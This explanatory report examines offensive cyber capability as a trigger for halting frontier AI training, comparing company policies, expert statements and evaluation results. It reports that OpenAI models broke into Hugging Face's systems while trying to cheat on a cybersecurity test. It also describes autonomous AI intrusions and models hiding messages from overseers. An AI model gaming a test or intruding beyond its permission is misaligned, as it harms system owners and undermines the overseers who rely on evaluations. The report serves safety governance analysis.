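# Offensive Cyber Capability as a Trigger for Halting Frontier AI Training

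## Software flaws, cyberattacks and the idea of a capability trigger

A cyber trigger is a stated level of offensive cyber capability that obliges someone to act once an AI model reaches it. One possible action is to halt training, the process that makes a model more capable. Some scientists, campaigners and AI developers have proposed such a halt for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their day. They would stop training once a model can, without human help, find and exploit serious software flaws or attack critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. A training halt differs from a release limit, which delays, refuses or restricts access to a model that already exists.

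### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. One unusually well-documented example was in Log4j, a free software component that records what other programs are doing. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit corporation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents, traced the flaw to July 2013 in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). A contributor had requested a new way to store and retrieve data and supplied the code for it, which the project team reviewed and accepted in the normal way. The feature worked, but it also let anyone who could influence what Log4j recorded run code of their choosing on the machine.

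For the next eight years the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, with no patch (a corrective update) available. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it to Apache and attached a proof of concept, which demonstrated that the flaw was usable. An exploit is working code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Writing one is a separate task from finding the flaw, and someone who knows about a flaw may still be unable to exploit it.

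The flaw became public before the patch was finished. Apache's volunteers were reviewing a fix in public on 29 November. A technology company later dated the earliest known exploitation to 1 December, and thought it looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration. The fix entered Apache's source code on 5 December. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, published a partly obscured picture of an exploit, and Apache rushed out the finished patch the next day. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to believe, but could not confirm, that the firm or someone close to it had worked out the flaw from a preliminary version of the fix. A fix can help attackers because comparing the old code with the new shows where the weakness was.

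From then on the flaw was an N-day, a disclosed vulnerability that attackers can still exploit on systems that haven't been patched. One company saw a surge of scanning for it in under two hours. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw 400 attempts to exploit it every second. Patching went more slowly. There was no list of the products that contained Log4j, and researchers found four more vulnerabilities in it before the end of December. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps "a decade or longer".

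The same panel was somewhat surprised to find less exploitation of the Log4j flaw than many experts had predicted. The flaw was public and had the highest possible severity score, yet by July 2022 the panel knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through it. The panel's data were patchy, however, because many organisations do not record such incidents. A trigger based on the ability to find such flaws would not measure harm directly.

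Security researchers also define zero-days in more than one way. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count a vulnerability as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. By that definition, the cutoff for Log4j is 10 December, when the patch came out, rather than 24 November, when Apache learned of the problem. Their team at Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, but it could count only those that someone had detected and disclosed.

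Attackers often don't need a zero-day. Charrier and colleagues describe a shrinking gap between the disclosure of N-days and their widespread use, particularly among espionage groups linked to China. Verizon's yearly survey of data breaches found that 31% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, putting exploitation ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the survey's 19 years (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Verizon also reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. A trigger that covered only zero-days would miss a model that excelled at exploiting publicly known flaws.

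### The stages of an intrusion

Getting in is only part of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage model of intrusions developed by the US defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a tool (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to gain entry (exploitation). The attacker then establishes a lasting foothold (installation), sets up a channel for directing the compromised machines from outside (command and control), and carries out the intended theft, sabotage or extortion (actions on objectives). An end-to-end attack is a complete intrusion, from choosing a way in to achieving the goal.

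These stages have never been equally hard. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind say complex attacks have been largely limited to well-resourced groups because they require vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering (deceiving people into granting access). Finding one zero-day can take months of expert research. To locate such bottlenecks, the team drew on records of past breaches and asked specialists to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases, though it concedes that these estimates are subjective and vary with context. The team worries mainly that AI could make such attacks affordable to many more attackers by automating the expensive stages, even if no single attack is new in kind.

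Attackers have already been able to buy scarce skills for some time. In 2025, for the first time in their records, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. Making one stage of an attack easier can also leave the next stage as the obstacle. An attacker whose model finds flaws quickly must still get past the target's monitoring and maintain access. Rodriguez and colleagues complained in early 2025 that tests of AI models concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evading defences and maintaining access, although models showed promise in all of these.

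### Making a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts these weights to improve the network's performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training, which often overlap. During pretraining, the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task.

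Post-training then shapes the base model for use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Code suits this method well because a machine can check whether a program works, without a person grading each attempt. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, systems that write working code also help to create malware, and a developer who trains a model to code is likely to give it some of that ability too, even without setting out to build a hacking tool.

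Next, engineers connect the model to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps. Scaffolding can help the model achieve more without changing its weights. The developer may use the resulting system internally before releasing the model, either through an online service it controls or as an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its release cannot be undone. Developers often update a model with more training after its release.

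A halt can come at any of these points. During pretraining, it stops a model whose abilities are still forming. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes a commitment by the developer Anthropic to monitor a model's capabilities during pretraining. Anthropic undertook to pause if they matched those of a model that needed stricter security than it had in place. A halt can also come during reinforcement learning. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back some of its larger training runs at this stage while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. A ban on internal use would come later still and leave the finished weights on the developer's servers, where a thief could copy them.

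Which stage of development a halt covers has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the end of 2025 improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A halt that covered only new pretraining runs would therefore still allow much of what had recently been improving models.

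### The five parts of a trigger

A capability trigger is a rule that requires someone to act when a model reaches a set level of a capability. It must specify the capability, the level, the test, the body that decides, and the required action, including the condition for ending it. If any of these is missing, the rule may look strict without obliging anyone to act.

The capability is the type of task the model can do, such as finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits or carrying out an end-to-end attack. The level is how well the model must do it, against what sort of target and with how much human help. Proposals range from a model that assists a novice to one that acts alone. A definition can easily name a capability but omit the level. For example, "a model that can find zero-days" describes both a model that finds one minor flaw in neglected software and a model that breaks the best-defended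 systems in the world.

The test is the procedure for establishing that a model has reached the level, and it needs a rule for doubtful results. A trigger can fire when the tests show that a model has the capability, or when they fail to show that the model lacks it. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model. Under this rule the trigger fires earlier, and the burden is greatest for developers whose tests are too weak to determine whether a model has the capability.

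Someone must then read the results and decide whether the model has crossed the line. This could be the developer, an outside evaluator, a national regulator or an international body. Under the OpenAI policy that METR examined, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group. Such people know the model better than any outsider could, but they are also responsible for a business that loses time and money by stopping.

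The last part of the trigger is the action, along with the condition for ending it. METR found that eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's rule for its highest capability level was to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and Meta's was to stop until it had identified adequate mitigations. Under both rules, the end of the halt depends on what the developer does about its own model. A halt could instead end when software makers had patched the most widely used programs, when an outside body gave permission, or on a fixed date, and its length would vary greatly depending on which condition was used. If the rule has no exit condition, the halt lasts until whoever ordered it decides to end it.

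### The basic case and the basic doubt

The case for a cyber trigger starts from an imbalance between attack and defence. An attacker needs only one usable weakness, while a defender has to protect every system at every stage. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because it speeds up work that used to require skilled labour. Defenders gain less at first, since patching and incident response require coordination between teams and care not to break working systems. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that frontier models could reshape cyber capabilities within months rather than years (Digital Watch, *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*). If attacks are speeding up while repair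 still moves at roughly the pace of the Log4j repairs, a halt gives defenders time they cannot get any other way, before a more dangerous model exists to be stolen or misused.

One objection to a halt is that it could hold back defenders as well as attackers, and might bind only some developers. A model that finds flaws for an attacker finds them equally well for the people who repair them, and the National Academies panel thought that AI might give defenders the stronger position in the long run. Paul England, a panel member, told Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the central task was to shorten the time between the bad period and the better one, which a halt might lengthen. The panel also expected controls on model access, model distribution and chip exports to slow the spread of offensive capability, but not for long, because the technology spreads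 so quickly around the world. It was not discussing training halts, but the same problem applies to them, since a halt that binds some developers leaves the others free to catch up. The panel also found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI cyber capabilities, and without one, developers and governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model had reached the trigger.

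## How statements, treaty drafts and company policies word the cyber condition

Cyber triggers are worded loosely enough that people can disagree about whether a model has reached one before anyone has run a test. Companies began to publish cyber conditions in 2023, and scientists and campaigners have since added their own. These conditions differ in what the model must be able to do, how much harm must be at stake and, most of all, what should happen next. The clearest requirement to stop development is in a company's voluntary policy, while the scientists' and campaigners' texts mostly restrict release or use.

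### Who wrote the texts and whom they bind

Two of the texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in October 2023. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposes five limits that AI should never cross, including one on cyberattacks. The April 2026 meeting in London produced a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research.

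Neither statement has legal force. Each Beijing red line begins "No AI system should", so alone it gives no person or institution a duty. The roadmap that follows the list assigns the duties. Under it, governments should register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, national regulators should adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to world markets should depend on an international audit of its rules.

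The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a campaign aimed at governments. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it around the UN General Assembly of September 2025. More than 300 public figures have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. They want an international agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The call itself does not mention cyberattacks. The cyber wording appears only as an example in the mid-2026 version of the campaign's answers to common questions. The organisers add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. Pachocki's signature therefore does not show that he favours a ban on any particular cyber capability.

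The Future Society also held a closed session on red lines with 76 experts from 16 countries in London on 4 December 2025, during the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the ideas that won notable support there, though not full consensus.

A company's policy binds only the company, which can usually rewrite it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are both voluntary. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. OpenAI meets its legal obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI rules through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026.

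Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI, have drafted a treaty that would bind states. It limits the computing power that developers may use and contains no cyber condition.

### The ability that counts

The Beijing red line on cyberattacks is a single sentence that rules out any AI system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Because of the words "able to", a system with this ability breaches the line even if the developer keeps it in a sealed laboratory and it never attacks anyone. The statement's red line on power-seeking, by contrast, is breached only when systems "take actions" that unduly increase their influence. IDAIS also included no exception for authorised work in the cyber line, although its red line on self-replication has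 one for copying with "explicit human approval and assistance". A model that a power company used to test its own network would still breach the cyber line if the same skill could cause serious losses elsewhere.

The word "autonomously" narrows the cyber line. For weapons of mass destruction, the Beijing drafters barred AI that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design them, which covers a model that merely helps people. They did not use that wording for cyberattacks. A model that trained thousands of amateurs to be competent intruders but always left the attacks to them would not cross the line, though the losses might be as large as those from autonomous attacks.

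The examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cover more ground. They would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", a category that includes at least three things:

- mass social engineering, in which AI helps novices to trick people out of their login details on a large scale;
- autonomous attacks on hardened critical infrastructure through the "full kill-chain", meaning every stage of an intrusion;
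- the discovery and exploitation of zero-days in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles".

The social-engineering condition concerns novice uplift, the increase in what an unskilled person can do with a model's help. A model can meet it without acting autonomously or exploiting a software flaw. The condition also fits poorly under its heading, since someone can steal many passwords without disrupting any infrastructure. The kill-chain condition is closer to the Beijing line, but its target is harder, because a hardened system has current defences and competent staff to maintain them.

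The patching condition depends on defenders as much as on the model. A model could meet it without further training because software maintainers had fallen behind, then stop meeting it once they caught up. It is also unclear when a patching cycle ends. Apache finished its Log4j patch in just over two weeks, yet vulnerable copies may remain in use for years. A model must be fast to outpace a cycle that ends when the maker publishes a fix, but human attackers already outpace one that ends when nearly everyone has installed the fix.

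OpenAI's wording is the most detailed. A model reaches the level that OpenAI calls High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do so by automating end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Above High is Critical, the level for abilities that bring a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. Either of two conditions is enough:

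- **The zero-day condition.** A model equipped with tools can find flaws and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervening.
- **The end-to-end condition.** A model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when its user supplies nothing more than a "high level desired goal".

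The zero-day condition requires exploits against many systems, so even a brilliant exploit against one system doesn't satisfy it. OpenAI gives no number for "many". The end-to-end condition has no such requirement, but the strategy must be novel. OpenAI's examples of novelty are new zero-days and new methods of command and control, which it considers the most serious threats because they are unpredictable and scarce. A model that repeatedly broke into well-run companies with stolen passwords and known techniques would therefore be High and, on a literal reading, not Critical, however much damage it did. Judging by the figures on N-days and stolen credentials, the attacks that organisations face most often need no novelty.

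*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticized the High threshold as vague. It also objected to the emphasis on automation, since AI might massively strengthen human attackers before it could replace them. It said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical on 1 September 2026, less than seventeen months after the revision.

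In that announcement OpenAI repeated the formal wording of both conditions and also summarised them for general readers. The summary describes a model that works across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a looser standard than working without human intervention, because a person could choose the targets, restart a stalled attempt or throw out false leads without guiding each step. An outside evaluator deciding a borderline case would need to know which standard OpenAI meant.

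Anthropic's current policy sets four thresholds, none of them for offensive cyber capability. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. A third covers misaligned AI systems (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in positions where they could commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The organisers of the Global Call cite the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as red lines already in operation, but concede that the companies' definitions would need harmonising and strengthening. Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold to match OpenAI's, harmonising their policies on cyber would take more than adjusting a number.

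The Future Society's Athens Roundtable report lists systems that can find and exploit zero-days on their own, faster and on a larger scale than defenders can handle, among the unacceptable cyber risks, but it sets no red line for that capability. The first of its two cyber red lines would ban the deployment of models capable of steganographic communication, in which a model hides messages to other systems or people inside ordinary-looking output. The second would keep sensitive datasets and infrastructure isolated from frontier models that have not passed rigorous security audits. A model could find zero-days in every major operating system and still comply with both. The report gives no reason for the omission.

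### Targets and harm

Only the Beijing statement makes harm part of the cyber condition itself, and it gives no figure. Its phrase "serious financial losses" might mean the ruin of one medium-sized firm or a shock to a national economy. The phrase also makes testing harder, because an evaluator can watch a model break into a copy of a company's network but can only estimate how much money the company would have lost. The loss depends on the company's backups and insurance, and on how quickly its staff notice the break-in.

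OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe only abilities, and the company considers harm earlier, when deciding which abilities to track. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar, and its definition includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Yet its top cyber level, Tier 3, repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s two Critical conditions almost word for word. The two documents therefore link the same ability to very different amounts of damage, presumably because the lower figures follow the law and the higher ones are OpenAI's own.

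The targets vary as well. The Beijing statement names none. The Global Call's general wording refers to critical infrastructure, and the kill-chain example adds that it must be hardened. OpenAI's zero-day condition covers "critical systems", which is broader in practice. OpenAI mentions military and industrial systems and its own infrastructure when it describes the danger, but the expert tests it cited in classifying Astra were against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Those programs run on hundreds of millions of machines, including some in power stations and hospitals. A model that could break them might still be unable to make a turbine fail, which takes knowledge of industrial equipment. A campaigner thinking of an attack on the electricity grid and an engineer thinking of a browser exploit could both support a trigger for "critical systems" but expect it to be met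 years apart.

### What must happen next

OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical cyber level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Because the clause uses the word "specified", read alone it lets development resume once OpenAI has written down what would count as adequate protection, even if that protection doesn't exist. Elsewhere, the policy closes most of that gap by requiring that safeguards for a Critical model "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Because the two requirements are separate, people who quote only the halt clause, as the Global Call's organisers do, may give an inaccurate picture of when the halt ends.

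The scope of the clause is also unclear because OpenAI doesn't define "further development". The phrase could mean more training of the model that crossed the threshold, training of its successors, or any work that improves either, including new scaffolding. When OpenAI applied the clause in August 2026, it paused some training runs and continued others under stricter controls.

OpenAI may also relax its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but the strength of the policy still depends partly on the least careful competitor.

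In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. An appendix adds commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. At each threshold, the policy now recommends a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, instead of the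 pause in the original policy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal document for regulators, is milder than its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further mitigation if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. The wording that triggers a halt in the *Preparedness Framework* therefore leads only to a limit on release in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A government that wanted to hold OpenAI to its promise to stop would have to rely on the voluntary policy, which the company is free to rewrite.

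The Beijing statement proposes using national rules and market access to prevent both the "development and deployment" of systems that breach the red lines. It places the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed" through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This proof has to come before a red line is crossed, but a developer normally learns what a model can do by training it, and a model that turns out to be able to carry out damaging attacks has already broken the rule. To comply, the developer would have to show before or during training that the ability would not emerge, and stop if it could not show this. That is stricter than OpenAI's clause, which takes effect when a model reaches the specified capability level. However, the Beijing statement does not explicitly order a halt, name anyone to order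 one or set a condition for resuming.

By April 2026 the emphasis had changed. Participants at the London meeting asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds that would "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", but did not ask anyone to stop training. They wanted the thresholds in a legal compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also recommended giving vetted defenders early access and checking the identity of users of the most capable models. According to the London statement, a delay need not be permanent. It gives time to assess the risk and repair flaws, and it matters most for open-weight models.

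The London text's assessment of the danger may explain the change. The participants wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level attack abilities within a year. A ban on creating systems with dangerous cyber abilities is less useful once such systems exist, and the practical problem becomes who can use them and when. Someone could equally argue that a halt was more urgent because the next generation would be worse, but the London text does not discuss that argument.

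The London proposal also leaves open how to decide which models to test. Testing is triggered by a capability threshold, so someone must already know roughly what a model can do. The compact would need a preliminary sign, such as a quick automated test or the amount of computing power used in training, to identify the models that need the full examination. The statement does not set the threshold's level either.

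The Global Call's organisers suggest a weaker restriction for cyber than for two other examples. For AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without authorisation, they suggest "prohibiting the development and deployment". For AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, they suggest a ban on deployment. For cyber, they suggest a ban only on "uncontrolled release". A company could train a model that met all the cyber conditions, use it internally and sell access to approved customers, provided that someone regarded this as controlled. Publishing the model's weights would surely count as uncontrolled. Most of the commercial market lies between those cases, and the wording does not make clear whether the ban would cover it.

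The Athens participants suggested thresholds, which they had yet to define, that would automatically bring in stricter rules and could signal when to slow development or stop it "entirely". This proposal appears in the part of the report on loss of control, where the concern is AI that improves itself or escapes oversight, and there is no equivalent in the cyber part.

| Text | Cyber condition | Targets or harm | What must follow | Type |
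|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | System able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously | Serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Rules that prevent development and deployment | Implies a training halt but does not order one |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Zero-day exploits in many systems, or novel end-to-end attacks, without human help | Hardened targets and critical systems | Halt development until safeguard standards exist, then apply safeguards during development | Training halt |
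| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, December 2025 | Covert communication; access to sensitive data | Sensitive datasets and infrastructure | Ban on deployment; restricted access | Limit on release and use |
| London statement, April 2026 | For governments and developers to define | None specified | Testing before deployment; delayed release | Release limit |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Same as the *Preparedness Framework* | Same targets; severe harm includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | No deployment while risk exceeds acceptable levels | Release limit |
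| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, mid-2026 | Mass social engineering by novices; autonomous kill-chain attacks; zero-day exploitation faster than patching | Critical infrastructure | No uncontrolled release | Release limit |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None among its four thresholds | Not applicable | Not applicable | No cyber trigger |
| MIRI draft treaty | None | Not applicable | Limits on computing power | Training limit, whatever the model's cyber ability |

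The MIRI draft avoids most of these wording problems because it sets a computing limit, which an inspector can check without deciding what "hardened" or "novel" means. But the limit does not depend on what a model can do, so it would stop a large model with no hacking ability and permit a small one with a great deal.

The *Global Call* comes closer than the others to cyber wording that a treaty could adopt. Its organisers envisage a binding agreement, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance. But negotiators who wanted a training halt would have to replace "uncontrolled release" with something stronger.

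### Wording under revision

OpenAI may not keep its halt clause in its current form. In the 2025 framework, the company expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. But on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During testing, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also published on 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, to connect its safeguards across training and deployment.

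OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and adds that the company is working on a framework to codify the practice. Under such a rule, training would continue only while the developer could document that it was safe, whereas the 2025 clause lets training continue until a model reaches a defined level of ability. This is close to the burden of proof that the Beijing statement placed on developers in 2024. The precise cyber threshold would then matter less, and the standard of evidence would matter more. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised governments concrete proposals on "pacing the frontier" soon.

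Anthropic delayed the release of its latest frontier model without a cyber threshold. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and it urged federal pauses in AI training (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

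## Three levels at which the trigger could be set

The cyber conditions in these texts describe three main abilities, any of which could trigger a halt. At the novice level, a model can help unskilled people carry out attacks. At the zero-day level, it can find and exploit unknown flaws as skillfully as top experts. At the end-to-end level, it can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar levels, running from assisted operations through autonomous discovery to autonomous intrusion. These levels trigger stricter safeguards instead of a halt, but either response requires deciding which ability is dangerous enough to act on.

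### Help to novices

Many people who would like to steal or extort money online lack the skill. A model that supplies the skill adds attackers, who mostly use known methods such as deceptive emails and exploits for unpatched flaws. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' policies, which differ on who counts as unskilled. Microsoft's refers to a "low-skilled actor" and Amazon's to someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Magic, a start-up, describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power, a budget few novices have.

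The direct way to test for this level is to give a model to some novices and withhold it from others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports such a trial, which the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to carry out three complete attack chains and gave half of the participants access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest chain, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

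A trigger that relied on this trial would probably not have fired. Yet *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour. The total cost was less than $20, and the prompts required no knowledge of hacking. The earlier participants had used chatbots, which advised them but left them to do the work. A novice with an agent hardly needs to learn anything, so a model can reach the novice level by becoming more autonomous as well as by becoming a better teacher.

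The argument for halting at this level is that unskilled people far outnumber expert hackers. The main difficulty is that publicly available models had solved RAND's challenges by spring 2026. A halt here would stop nearly every frontier developer at once, while would-be attackers kept the tools they already had. Anterola and colleagues also judge that defensive AI is most mature against phishing and ordinary malware, though this is their opinion rather than a measurement.

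### Expert discovery of unknown flaws

Installing updates promptly, the advice defenders hear most often, does not protect against zero-days. A model that could find and exploit them would expand a capability that leading states and spyware vendors already have. It would also extend that capability to criminal groups and smaller states that have money and operators but no research team. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Five Eyes agencies expect the most advanced AI operations to stay with highly capable states. They also expect wider access to tools to make attacks easier for criminals and politically motivated hackers.

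Evidence for this level can be unusually solid, because the software's maker can confirm that a flaw is real and was previously unknown. It is harder to show that finding the flaw took expert skill. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes expert-level tasks as typically requiring ten or more years of experience. Meta's policy uses cost and time instead. In one of its scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and does so for much less than the black-market price.

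A halt at the zero-day level would come while attackers still needed people to run the rest of an intrusion. It would also limit the supply of the skill that has been hardest to buy. But the ability does not depend on the model alone. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that researchers put a mid-range open-weight model into a system of cooperating agents and found ten zero-days in Google's Chrome browser, all of which Google confirmed. Ten discoveries in one program are little evidence of how well the system could exploit them, so they don't support HSToday's conclusion that it matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Still, better scaffolding can take an existing model to the discovery part of this level, and a halt that covered only training would not prevent that.

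### Autonomous attacks on hardened targets

At the end-to-end level, an attacker states a goal and the model carries out the whole attack. The number of attacks then depends more on computing power than on trained staff. Anyone who could pay for that computing power and get past the developer's safeguards would gain the ability to attack a well-run organisation. The model could also attack without a malicious user, and OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra to cover both this case and misuse.

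Anterola and colleagues propose measuring this ability by counting how often a model completes a 32-step intrusion into a simulated corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. The proposed trigger fires when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough, so more attempts make the trigger more likely to fire. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 10% chance of setting it off in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. The team therefore wants evaluators to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance.

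Even ten successes out of ten would not show that a model could beat a hardened target. UK AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks lack some security features, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

Human effort is the last major limit on the number of sophisticated attacks, which is the best reason to stop training before a model can replace it. But a trigger at this level may fire too late to protect anyone from the model that sets it off. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A developer that waits for proof of autonomous intrusion must contain a model with that ability inside its own test environment.

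### Why the levels need not arrive in order

A model can reach the three levels out of order. One that finds zero-days at expert level may fail to run a long intrusion, and another may help many novices without finding new vulnerabilities. According to an analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Even the zero-day level therefore combines two skills that improve at different rates.

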